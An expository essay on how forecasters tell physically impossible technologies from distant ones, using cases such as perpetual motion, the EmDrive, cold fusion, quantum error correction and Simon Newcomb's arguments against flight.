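# Telling physically impossible technologies from merely distant ones in forecasting

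## What "impossible" and "distant" mean in a forecast

Technology forecasters try to predict which machines, materials and techniques people will be able to make, and roughly when. Part of their job is to sort proposals that nobody can carry out today into the physically impossible and the distant. A technology is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out, whatever skill, time or money anyone spends. An example is a perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without a source of energy. A technology is distant if no known law forbids it but nobody can yet build it, such as a ship that carries people to another star.

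Informed people have often confused impossible technologies with distant ones, partly because people use the word "impossible" for at least four different claims.

### Four claims behind one word

In its strongest sense, "impossible" means that the description of a technology contradicts itself. Nobody will ever write a program that finds the largest prime number, because Euclid proved that there isn't one, and no discovery in physics could change that.

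A weaker claim is that physics forbids the thing. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, makes this claim exact as part of a proposal to restate physics as a theory of which transformations can be brought about and which cannot. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could retain its ability to perform it again. Otherwise the task is impossible. To apply this definition, a forecaster has to describe the whole task, including its energy supply and waste, because a wheel that turns for years on mains power breaks no law. It also helps to know whether an objection rules out one design or every design. A critic may say that a perpetual motion machine will fail because its axle exerts too little torque on the wheel. That may be true, but the inventor can then modify the axle, whereas the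 conservation of energy rules out the modified machine as well.

Often people who call a technology impossible mean only that it can't be built with present means. In the nineteenth century, the English mathematician Charles Babbage spent much of his life and fortune, and £17,000 of government money, on mechanical computing engines, and never completed one. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told the story in a 1962 chapter, reprinted in the Fabius Maximus blog post *Arthur C. Clarke*. Babbage's gears needed more precise engineering than was then possible. A dozen years after Babbage died, a biographer wrote that the machine would doubtless "forever remain, a theoretical possibility". London's Science Museum now has a working Difference Engine, the simpler of his two designs, and electronic computers do everything he wanted from the other.

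Finally, a thing may be possible but never worth doing. Deutsch considers turning a mass *m* of hydrogen into a mass *M* of gold with a supply of energy *E*. Relativity forbids this when *E* is less than (*M* − *m*)*c*², where *c* is the speed of light. With more energy than that, a particle accelerator could in principle do it. Starting from almost no hydrogen, a kilogram of gold would take at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or 25 billion kilowatt-hours, which at one cent each comes to $250 million. With a kilogram or more of hydrogen there is no theoretical minimum, but real accelerators waste nearly all the energy they draw, so someone who says that you can't make gold from hydrogen probably means that it would cost too much.

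### Whether and when

Forecasting an unbuilt technology requires asking whether it can ever exist and, if so, when it will. Logic and physics bear on the first question, while tools, money and demand bear on the second. Even a technology that physics allows will never be built if nobody ever wants to pay for it.

The forecast "not in my lifetime" doesn't distinguish impossible technologies from distant ones. One person may say it because they think a law of nature rules the technology out, and another because they expect it in sixty years. These two people should disagree about most other questions about the technology, such as whether more research money would help.

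Experts also blur the two terms. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American civilian science during the war, told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles was "impossible for many years". Read literally, that means possible but distant. Clarke made the opposite slip in a piece on life in the year 2001, written around 1970. He listed contact with intelligent aliens and the development of ultra-intelligent machines as certain to happen, though "nobody knows when", but wrote in the same paragraph that the machines would probably arrive by 2001.

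### Clarke, Kaku and Deutsch on the limits of the possible

Clarke sorted bad forecasts into two kinds in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in a pair of chapters called "Hazards of Prophecy". The first chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), covers the failure of nerve, in which a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. For example, when Thomas Edison announced in 1878 that he was working on an incandescent lamp, gas shares fell and the British Parliament set up a committee, whose expert witnesses dismissed the idea. The Post Office's chief engineer, William Preece, called dividing electric light among many lamps a will-o'-the-wisp. Clarke's most famous example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued against heavier-than-air flight when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

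A failure of imagination is more forgivable. The forecaster reasons correctly from the available facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never know the chemical make-up of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from the light they give off or absorb, proved him wrong, and within fifty years of his death most of astronomy was astrophysics. Clarke did not think anyone could have foreseen the instrument.

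A forecaster can guard against the first of these two failures by reading the specialists and redoing their calculations. The second involves facts nobody has discovered yet, so the only protection is to reserve some probability for surprises.

From these cases Clarke drew what people now call his first law. A distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is possible is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong". The law is a fair warning, but it is no evidence of how often such dismissals fail, because Clarke collected the ones that proved wrong and did not count the ones that held up. He accepted at least one of the latter himself, calling perpetual motion a "wild-and-woolly dream". Isaac Asimov, a fellow science-fiction writer, later added a corollary that when the lay public fervently supports an idea that elderly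 scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

The physicist Michio Kaku offered a finer sorting in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008). Kaku's Class I technologies are impossible today but break no known law, as The Independent's *Physics of the Impossible, By Michio Kaku* explains. Summaries by Skeptic magazine and by Lippincott (2008), in *Theories of possibility*, fill in the rest:

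| Class | Relation to known physics | When it might come | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Breaks no known law | Within a century or two | Force fields, invisibility, teleportation, robots, starships |
| II | Lies at the edge of what physicists know | Millennia to millions of years | Time machines, faster-than-light travel |
| III | Breaks known laws | Perhaps never | Perpetual motion, precognition (seeing the future) |

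The problem with the scheme is that its second and third columns describe different things. Skeptic defines the classes by their relation to physics, while the publisher, Penguin Random House, presents them as a ranking by date. The two orders may not agree, because a machine that breaks no known law could still take ten thousand years if the materials are hard to make or nobody pays for it. Kaku writes that if Class III technologies such as perpetual motion or precognition did turn out to be possible, our understanding of physics would have to shift fundamentally. He is right to include this caveat, because a forecaster can only use the laws known so far. Lippincott notes that Kaku quotes the physicist A. A. Michelson, who announced in 1894, six years before quantum theory, that physicists had found all the more important fundamental laws.

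Clarke had ended the first of his chapters with the much bolder rule that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. This seems hard to refute, since anyone can say of an unbuilt machine that nobody wanted it enough. Deutsch defends the more careful claim that, given the right knowledge, people can achieve whatever the laws of physics do not forbid. He argues that if something still prevents a task that no law forbids, the obstacle may be a local lack of knowledge or wealth, which more knowledge or wealth would remove. The alternative is an obstacle that no knowledge could ever overcome. But a true statement that no knowledge could ever overcome it would itself express a law of nature, so a law would forbid the task after all.

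One complaint is that this is a tautology. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* puts it roughly as "if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it". The same essay replies that the claim has content because it denies any further barrier between what physics allows and what people can learn to do. That seems correct, and it means a forecaster can usefully ask anyone who says "never" on technical grounds to name the physical law that forbids the technology. Deutsch makes this demand explicitly, and remarks that such disputes, including the old ones over aeroplanes and nuclear power, have depended more on the participants' intuitions than on science. The demand does not rely on the rest of constructor theory, which helps because Ord (2014), in *New theory probes the fundamental limits of technology*, thought it too early to say what role the theory would have.

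The more serious objection is that Deutsch's claim gives no date or cost. Deutsch partly agrees. In *The Principle of Optimism*, he describes optimism as a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success". He also includes time and money in his claim, which is that either the laws of physics forbid solving a problem in a given time with the resources available, or there is a way to do it. Even if that is true, a forecaster cannot tell which of the two holds, because the solution may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. Deutsch concludes that no one could have put a probability on the success of the American Moon project until it was far advanced. But a government deciding whether to fund such a project will act on some estimate of the odds, even an unstated one, and it does better to write that estimate down.

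### Existence proofs and AGI

A forecaster can sometimes settle whether a technology is possible without any theory, by finding an existence proof, which is something already in the world that does what the technology would do. Birds are heavier than air and they fly, so no physical law forbids heavier-than-air flight. But an existence proof doesn't show when the technology will arrive. People had watched birds throughout history before anyone built an aeroplane. It also covers only the task that the example performs, so the flight of birds was not proof that a machine could carry passengers.

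Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, so the obvious comparison is the human brain. Some definitions add physical tasks, and for those the brain alone is not the right comparison, because people also use their hands and senses to do physical work.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it requires physical ability. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures cognitive abilities and omits motor skills and touch, on the grounds that these reflect the quality of a system's actuators and sensors. A widely used 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues, summarised in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), treats physical ability as making a system more general but does not require it. *Physical AI* (2026) sets a harder target, "Physical AGI", which must also act reliably in the physical world and solve unfamiliar problems there about as well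 as capable humans. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". How much physical work, such as plumbing and nursing, that includes depends on how one counts. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes the charter as evidence that the term has no precise meaning.

Two people can disagree about whether AGI exists even if they agree about what every existing machine can do. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Someone whose definition includes physical tasks could agree about everything Astra can do and still call AGI distant. A forecast about AGI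 therefore has to specify first which tasks count.

### The cost of each error, and an order of checks

Mistaking an impossible technology for a distant one wastes money and years of work. Inventors have pursued perpetual motion for hundreds of years. Their backers lose money and trust, and become more sceptical of the next unusual proposal, which may be sound. A quick check limits the waste and occasionally leads to something useful. In the 1930s, British scientists found that a radio "death ray" would not work, but the inquiry led them to a way of detecting aircraft, as Physics World's *Mission impossible* recounts.

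The opposite error leaves people unprepared. Clarke's main example is Bush's testimony on rockets. The atomic bomb weighed about five tons, so anyone could work out that a rocket to carry it between continents would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 tons for Germany's wartime V-2. By Clarke's account, the Pentagon then virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost half a decade, while the Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket and used it to reach space first. Clarke campaigned for spaceflight and tells this as a morality tale. Bush's date was not absurd, since the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957, twelve years after he testified. His advice, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking," was the damaging part of the testimony.

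A forecaster can avoid much of this by taking the checks in a fixed order, for AGI as for anything else:

1. Ask whether a law of nature forbids the technology.
2. If somebody offers an argument that it can never exist, look for premises about designs, materials or methods that the law itself does not supply.
3. Calculate whether known physics is enough to build it.
4. If known physics is not enough, name the discovery that is missing.
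5. If the case against it is that it resembles some other absurd idea, ask what the resemblance is worth.
6. Put a probability on "never", and spread the rest over dates.

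## Checking whether a law of nature forbids the technology

A forecaster makes this check by drawing an imaginary boundary around the device, listing everything that crosses it (fuel, electricity, heat, exhaust, light), and comparing the list with what the device is supposed to do. Most proposals that fail the check violate at least one of four limits.

Energy is conserved, so a machine can't put out more energy over a full cycle than it takes in. Momentum is also conserved, so a spacecraft can speed up only by throwing something, even just light, in the opposite direction or by pushing against something outside it.

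Violations of the second law of thermodynamics are easier to miss, because a machine can conserve energy and still break this law. A ship that took in seawater, drove its propellers with the water's heat and dropped ice behind it would create no energy. It would still be impossible, because an engine can't keep turning heat into work without passing some of the heat to something colder, and the ship has nothing colder to pass it to. The largest share of the heat that can become work is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*c and *T*h are the temperatures of the cold and hot sides, measured from absolute zero. An engine running between surface water at 25 °C and deep water at 5 °C can convert at most 6.7% of the heat it draws.

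Neither matter nor information travels faster than light. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so a probe sent there can't report back until at least 8.4 years after launch.

### Perpetual motion and the decision of 1775

Inventors designed perpetual motion machines for some 700 years before anyone could state the law against them. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces the idea to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II, who in the twelfth century proposed a wheel with weights on its rim that would shift as it turned, so that it never found a balance. Some scientists began to reason from the repeated failures of such machines. In the late sixteenth century the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin assumed that gravity alone can't drive a machine forever, and from this he correctly worked out the forces on weights resting on a slope.

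In the 1710s a German inventor who called himself Orffyreus seemed to prove the assumption wrong. His largest wheel was twelve feet across, and waxed linen hid its mechanism. His patron, the ruler of Hesse-Kassel, sealed the wheel in a room for several weeks and found it turning rapidly when he broke the seals. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz recommended the invention to the Russian court. Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, wrote to Isaac Newton that no outside power turned the wheel.

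'S Gravesande had a calculation to show that such a wheel was possible. A body that falls from a height *h* reaches a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so a fall of four feet gives only twice the speed of a fall of one foot. He took the conserved quantity to be mass times speed, as René Descartes had taught. On that view, raising a weight four feet takes two units of motion, but the weight would deliver four units if it came down in four separate drops of one foot, each ending on a solid step. The extra two units would be available to overcome friction and do useful work.

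'S Gravesande then dropped weights onto wax and soft clay and measured the dents. Their depth grew with the height of the fall, and therefore with the square of the speed. By that measure, the lift takes four units and the drops return four, leaving no surplus. In 1722 he withdrew the argument, which had used correct arithmetic but the wrong law.

John Desaguliers, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, gave the argument that physicists still use. The speed a weight can gain from gravity depends only on its drop in height. After a full turn every weight is back at its starting height, so gravity has added no energy to replace what friction removed. This holds for every arrangement of weights, so Desaguliers did not need to see the mechanism under the linen. In 1727 Orffyreus's maid ran away and revealed that members of the household had turned the wheels from the next room,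 but 's Gravesande replied that he paid little attention to what a servant could say about machines.

The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines on 3 May 1775. According to the historian Jacob, the immediate cause was a submission from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, his second attempt at squaring the circle, in which π came out as 256/81, or about 3.16. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on that problem since 1686. The minutes mention only the circle, but the ban also covered perpetual motion machines. The Academy explained that such machines were impossible because a driving force can only produce an effect equal to its cause, even without friction.

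It also gave practical reasons. It had learned from seventy years of experience that refuting false solutions did not discourage the people who proposed them, and it said that the obsession had ruined families. Jacob thinks it exaggerated the harm, because only about ten of some 150 circle-squarers defended their work unreasonably.

The Academy had good reasons for refusing to read papers on perpetual motion, even though physicists did not state the conservation of energy in general form until the 1840s. Such machines had failed for centuries, and mechanics made correct predictions when one assumed they were impossible. The Academy also had an argument against them that applied to any design. Refusing to read the papers risked little as well, because an inventor with a working wheel did not need a committee's approval to sell its power to a miller.

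### The EmDrive

The EmDrive is a closed metal cone filled with microwaves. Its inventor, the British engineer Roger Shawyer, said that it pushes itself even though nothing leaves it. This claim fails the momentum check, and a short calculation shows that it also fails the energy check.

*Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum*, by White, March and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center, reported that an EmDrive produced 1.2 millinewtons of thrust per kilowatt. A device that only shines a beam of light out of the back gets 0.0033 millinewtons per kilowatt, about 360 times less. The power a force delivers equals the force times the speed, so at the reported ratio, an EmDrive moving faster than about 830 kilometres per second relative to its launch site would gain kinetic energy faster than it used electricity. Someone could then use it to drive a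 generator and keep the surplus energy. For the light-beam device, the break-even speed is the speed of light, which no craft can reach.

The NASA team hung a copper cone about 23 centimetres long on a torsion pendulum, an arm that swings sideways under a tiny force. They pumped out the air and ran the device at 40, 60 and 80 watts. In one run at about 60 watts they reported a force of 106 ± 6 micronewtons, and they found no ordinary cause for it in a control test.

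The thrust was hard to isolate because a heat sink expanded as the electronics warmed up, shifting the balance of the arm. White and colleagues acknowledged that in vacuum this drift was slightly larger than the thrust signal and pushed the reading the same way. Their result therefore depended on separating the two, which they did by fitting a line to the later part of the curve and projecting it back to the moment the power came on.

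The apparent thrust may also have come from the wiring. *An Experiment About Parallel Circuit And The Lorentz Forces On Wires* (2015) examined an earlier NASA test in which experimenters measured the "thrust" of a dummy load and subtracted it. The cone's shell made electrical contact with the balance, but the dummy load probably did not. Current could therefore have taken different paths in the two cases, so the subtraction would not have cancelled the magnetic forces on the wires.

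Martin Tajmar's laboratory in Dresden tried to remove such errors one at a time. In 2018 it measured thrust under conditions that should have produced little or none. In *Marc Millis on Mach Effect Thruster, EmDrive Tests*, Millis (2018) thought it was too early to draw conclusions, partly because the device had received only 2 watts instead of the usual 60. The team suspected that power cables were interacting with the Earth's magnetic field, so, according to New Atlas, it switched to an on-board battery. It also built a balance that held the thruster on a bearing, which removed most of the drift caused by heat.

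The thrust then vanished. *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021) reports that any remaining force was smaller than the force of light at the same power, which rules out the earlier results by a factor of at least a hundred. In Universe Today's *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021), Tajmar says that his team reproduced apparent forces like NASA's and made them disappear by changing how the engine hung. The false signal appeared because heat had warped the fastenings and moved the scale's zero point. Reproducing and removing the false signal is much better evidence than a null result alone, which a believer can blame on a badly tuned device.

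### Cold fusion

No conservation law forbids cold fusion, so judging it takes more care. When two nuclei of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, fuse, they release a great deal of energy. But both nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other. In stars, heat drives nuclei together. At room temperature, they can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle occasionally gets through a barrier it lacks the energy to overcome.

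In 1989 the physicists Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated how often the two nuclei in an ordinary deuterium molecule fuse. They got about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ times a second, or a few fusions a year in a mass of deuterium equal to the Sun's.

The rate at which nuclei fuse depends on how close together they are. If a muon, a particle about 200 times as heavy as an electron, replaces the electron, it pulls the nuclei some 200 times closer and they fuse readily, even in the cold. Physicists first saw this in 1956. No law of nature forbids fusion at room temperature, but nobody has built a power source this way because muons take too much energy to make and decay too quickly.

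On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had achieved fusion in a glass cell. They had passed a current through heavy water using a palladium electrode, which absorbs deuterium. They reported more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimetre of palladium, lasting for days, and said that no chemical reaction could explain it.

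Counting neutrons helps test a claim of fusion heat. About half of ordinary deuterium fusions release a neutron, so each watt of fusion heat comes with nearly a trillion neutrons per second. Cells emitting that many would have killed the people standing next to them. Fleischmann and Pons reported roughly a billion times too few neutrons for the heat they claimed, and attributed most of that heat to an unknown nuclear process.

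Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Teams at Caltech, MIT and Harwell in England found neither the heat nor the radiation, and the Caltech group pointed out that uneven temperatures in a poorly stirred cell could be mistaken for excess heat. Some laboratories did see excess heat intermittently, but nobody found a procedure that others could follow reliably. In November 1989 a panel of the US Department of Energy judged the evidence unpersuasive and advised against a special research programme.

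Starting in 2015, Google spent about $10 million on a new investigation of cold fusion, involving about thirty researchers. Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues reported the results in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, published in *Nature* in 2019. They tried palladium loaded with hydrogen, metal powders heated in hydrogen gas, and palladium wires bombarded with deuterium ions, and found no evidence of the claimed effect. They also found it very hard to pack as much hydrogen into palladium as believers say the effect needs, so they did not claim to have tested every condition.

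Theory predicts that fusion in ordinary matter is extremely slow, and thirty years of measurements agree. But the case against cold fusion rests on a calculated rate and on assumptions about what happens inside a metal, so it is less secure than the case against Orffyreus's wheel, which would have to break a conservation law. Cold fusion would only need something in the palladium to raise the rate enormously and hide the neutrons. A very small probability is right for cold fusion, and $10 million was not an absurd price for checking it.

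### Von Neumann's proof and Bell's criticism

Some claims that a technology is impossible rest on a no-go theorem, a mathematical proof that the laws of physics rule something out. Even if the proof is valid, its conclusion can be wrong if one of its premises is false.

The best-known example concerns quantum mechanics, which usually gives only the odds of each measurement result. Some physicists suspected that particles have additional properties, called hidden variables, that determine each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no such variables could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Most physicists considered the matter settled for about three decades.

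One of von Neumann's premises was that, for any two measurable quantities *A* and *B*, the average of *A* + *B* equals the average of *A* plus the average of *B*. This is true in quantum mechanics, even when nobody can measure *A* and *B* together. Von Neumann also required it of the hidden states. But in a hidden state every quantity has one definite value, which is also its average, so he was requiring the values themselves to add up.

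John Bell, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, showed in a 1966 paper why a hidden-variable theory need not assume that the value of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their values. Take an electron's spin along two directions at right angles, in units where each measurement gives +1 or −1. The sum of the two corresponds to a measurement along the diagonal, which gives +√2 or −√2. No combination of +1 and −1 adds up to either. The assumption therefore rules out hidden variables immediately, but there was never any reason to apply it to them. Measuring along the diagonal means turning the magnet and doing a different experiment, whose result need not be the sum of two results that nobody obtained.

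The philosopher Grete Hermann had made much the same objection in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory with the same predictions as quantum mechanics, which showed that the no-go theorem had not ruled out such theories.

Some scholars, including Jeffrey Bub and Dennis Dieks, think Bell was unfair to von Neumann. They read von Neumann as trying to exclude only hidden variables that keep the mathematical structure of quantum quantities, and he did exclude those. If they are right, the mistake was made by readers who remembered his conclusion but forgot which theories it covered. A forecaster can make the same mistake with any theorem.

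Bell later proved his own no-go theorem, which excludes hidden variables if influences can't travel faster than light and the choice of measurement is independent of the hidden variables. It doesn't exclude Bohm's theory, because that theory allows faster-than-light influences. Bell's theorem has held up better than von Neumann's largely because physicists know its assumptions.

### Whether noise forbids quantum computers

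A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and for some problems it would need far fewer steps than any ordinary machine. Qubits are fragile, and stray heat or an imperfect control pulse corrupts them. In the 1990s several groups proved that if each operation fails rarely enough, and the failures are not too strongly correlated, engineers can spread one "logical" qubit over many physical ones and make its error rate as low as they like. This result, called the threshold theorem, shows that something is possible, but like a proof of impossibility, it applies only where its premises hold.

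Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued since the 2000s that nature doesn't allow the conditions quantum error correction needs. He accepts quantum mechanics but claims that small, noisy quantum devices have so little computing power that an ordinary computer can imitate them. He reasons that good error correction is harder to achieve than beating an ordinary computer, so such devices can't reach it, and engineers won't be able to push the noise low enough. He has also predicted that errors in entangled qubits, whose states are linked, will tend to occur together. His argument doesn't apply to ordinary computers because simple majority voting protects their bits, and even very weak devices can take a majority vote.

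Kalai's argument is weakest where it moves from mathematics to actual machines. His results on computing power describe what happens as a device grows while its noise rate stays fixed, but they don't set a minimum noise level for a device with a hundred qubits. To his credit, he still drew a testable prediction from the argument and said that high-quality error correction would prove him wrong.

To test whether hardware is below the error threshold, researchers build the same error-correcting code at several sizes. A bigger code makes fewer errors below the threshold but more above it, where the extra qubits add more noise than they correct. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reported such a test on Google's Willow chip in December 2024. Each step up in size cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest version used 101 qubits, made an error in 0.143%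 of correction cycles, and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip. If the trend continued, a logical qubit with one error in a million cycles would take about 1,457 physical qubits.

The same paper also reports some evidence for Kalai's view. The team used a simpler code that guards against only one type of error, which let them look for much rarer failures, and found bursts of correlated errors about once an hour. On earlier chips, such bursts came about every ten seconds, and a change in the chip's design removed most of them. Because engineers could reduce this noise several-hundredfold, it looks more like a defect in the chips than the result of a law of nature.

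Kalai replied on his blog that people should treat Google's claims with caution, because the extraordinary ones might result from methodological errors. He had reason to be suspicious, having spent years with the statisticians Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham examining the data behind Google's 2019 claim to have outperformed ordinary computers. But his objection applies only to Google's results. In November 2025 a Harvard-led group reported below-threshold error correction on entirely different hardware, using up to 448 atoms held by lasers. A month later a team at the University of Science and Technology of China reported a factor of 1.4 per step on a superconducting chip of its own.

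The three groups could all have made the same mistake, but that is unlikely. Kalai's argument could still hold in a weaker form, in which some correlated noise appears only in much larger machines, because none of these experiments ran a long computation on thousands of logical qubits. But the weaker form lacks the prediction that made the original worth testing. On this evidence, a large quantum computer is distant rather than physically impossible.

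### How the check misleads

People sometimes call a technology physically impossible because they mistake a limit on one design for a limit on all designs. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated how much of the Sun's energy a solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction can turn into electricity. The modern value is about 34% in ordinary sunlight. Engineers have passed 47% by stacking several junctions, each tuned to a different colour, and focusing sunlight on them. The thermodynamic limit for any number of junctions is around 87%.

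The opposite mistake is to try to get around a real law by appealing to undiscovered physics. 'S Gravesande still believed in Orffyreus after his clay experiments. Jenkins describes how he adopted Johann Bernoulli's suggestion that some other "active principle" assisted gravity, a view he held for the rest of his life. Supporters of the EmDrive proposed that it pushes against the quantum vacuum, and Fleischmann and Pons attributed their results to an unknown nuclear process.

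Such appeals are occasionally right. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off enough heat to melt more than its own weight of ice every hour, with no visible source of energy. The source turned out to be inside the atom, so the conservation of energy still held. But other laboratories could measure the heat for themselves, and the new physics soon explained much else. The wheel was the only evidence for Bernoulli's principle. A force that could turn a twelve-foot wheel in Kassel for weeks ought to have disturbed other machinery too, including the large collection of clocks that Orffyreus's patron kept.

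## Testing the premises of an impossibility argument, with flight as the case

Someone may argue that a technology can never exist even when no law of nature plainly forbids it. Such an argument often starts from a real law and adds auxiliary assumptions, which are premises about designs, materials or methods that don't follow from the law. To test the argument, a forecaster writes out every premise, including the unstated ones, and asks where each one comes from. The forecaster then looks up the latest figure for any measured quantity a premise depends on, and looks for alternatives to any particular design it assumes.

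Simon Newcomb's argument against the aeroplane is a good one to practise on, because he was an able mathematician and gave his reasons at length. He published *Is the Airship Coming?* in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. He returned to the subject in the New York weekly *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew. He combined the two articles in a chapter of *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906).

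### Newcomb's argument

Newcomb treated balloons separately and thought that very large ones might work. His argument against machines heavier than air comes to this:

1. If a builder doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold.
2. The larger engine gives more than four times the power of the smaller one, but less than eight times.
3. Small machines therefore fly most easily, and above some size no machine can fly.
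4. With existing metals and engines, that size is too small to carry a person.
5. A machine whose engine stopped would drop out of the air, so any breakdown would be fatal.

He concluded that a machine able to carry even one man required "some new metal or some new force". He predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He also compared flight to squaring the circle and to making rain with dynamite, but the argument above doesn't depend on those comparisons.

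Strictly speaking, Newcomb did not call flight physically impossible. He allowed that physicists might one day learn to control gravity. In a passage from the 1903 article, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents. In the 1906 book he weakened this to "not impossible", although the Wrights had flown by then. So he treated the aeroplane as a distant technology and wrongly thought it needed a great discovery.

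### Finishing the calculation

Newcomb's geometry is correct, but he stopped before working out how much power the larger machine needs. The lift on a wing of a given shape and tilt is proportional to its area times the square of its speed. When the machine's dimensions double, each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much weight. The square of the speed must therefore double, so the machine has to fly √2, or about 1.4, times as fast.

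The power needed is drag times speed. For machines of the same shape flying at the same tilt, drag is a fixed fraction of weight, so it rises eightfold. Speed rises by a factor of 1.4, so the larger machine needs 8 × 1.4, or about 11, times the power, but by Newcomb's account its engine gives at most 8 times. He was therefore right that enlarging a machine makes flight harder.

Newcomb's best-known illustration leaves out the change of speed. He imagined a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case that could fly around a room carrying a button. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the 1903 article, already includes this example. Newcomb said that a copy twice as large in every dimension might carry two or three buttons but not more than four, because the total weight it could lift would only quadruple.

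That is true only if both machines fly at the same speed. If the small machine weighs *w* and the button *b*, the larger machine's wings can hold up 4(*w* + *b*), but the machine itself weighs 8*w*, which leaves 4(*b* − *w*) for cargo. For the larger machine to carry two or three buttons, the small one would have to weigh between a quarter and a half as much as its button. If the small one weighed as much as its button, the larger one could carry nothing. But if the larger machine flew 1.4 times as fast, its wings could hold up eight times the small machine's loaded weight and it could carry eight buttons, so the real limit is whether its engine is powerful enough. Newcomb knew that speed adds lift, because the same chapter explains that a wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough.

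### Finding the size at which flight becomes impossible

The same calculation works for any enlargement. If a builder multiplies every dimension by *s*, the machine needs *s*^3.5 times the power, but the engine supplies at most *s*³ times as much. The ratio of available to required power therefore falls as 1/√*s*. If a small machine has *m* times the power it needs, a builder can enlarge it until *s* = *m*², when it weighs *m*⁶ times as much.

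A model with twice the power it needs could be scaled up to four times its length and 64 times its weight. A 30-pound model with 1.7 times the power it needs could reach 750 pounds, about what the Wrights' aeroplane weighed with a pilot. These figures are the best case, because they assume that the engine's power keeps pace with its weight and that the frame stays strong enough. Still, they show how much the maximum size depends on the engine's power-to-weight ratio. Newcomb gave no figure for this ratio, either in his law or separately.

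Octave Chanute, a retired railway engineer who had become the leading authority on flying machines, collected many of the available figures on engine weight in a survey that *Popular Science Monthly* published in March 1904. Chanute (1904) records that the steam engine on Henri Giffard's airship of 1852 weighed 462 pounds and gave three horsepower, or 154 pounds per horsepower. The electric motor on a French army airship of 1885 weighed about 130 pounds per horsepower. In 1897 the French inventor Clément Ader had a 40-horsepower steam engine that weighed about 7 pounds per horsepower.

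Some earlier engines were also light. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and produced slightly more than one horsepower. This was John Stringfellow's engine, which won a prize in London in 1868. The weight excluded water and fuel, and the power was calculated from the pressure on the piston, so the engine would have performed worse in flight. Even so, anyone arguing in 1901 that engines were too heavy needed to explain why engines like Stringfellow's and Ader's were not light enough.

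The argument had been much stronger a century earlier. The English landowner George Cayley designed a glider with fixed wings and a tail in 1804, and worked out how much power a full-sized machine would need. *The Achievement of Flight* (2003), a history published by NASA, suggests that he then spent decades on balloons largely because steam engines with their boilers weighed too much. A forecaster who still objected in 1901 that engines were too heavy was using an out-of-date measurement.

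### One design and every design

Newcomb's law compares two machines built to the same design. In 1906 he drew a much broader conclusion, that "no possible combination of known substances", known machinery and known forces could make a practical machine for flying people long distances. He thought this had been proved as completely as any physical fact could be.

Alexander Graham Bell, the inventor of the telephone, had already pointed out that a builder could join many small machines together instead of enlarging one in proportion, so that weight and wing area would grow at the same rate. In the 1906 chapter Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true" and said he had meant his law to cover only machines of the same design. He joked that enough humming-birds could carry an excursion party, and asked how anyone would combine their forces. That was a fair engineering question, but his argument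 now depended on the answer and was no longer a proof.

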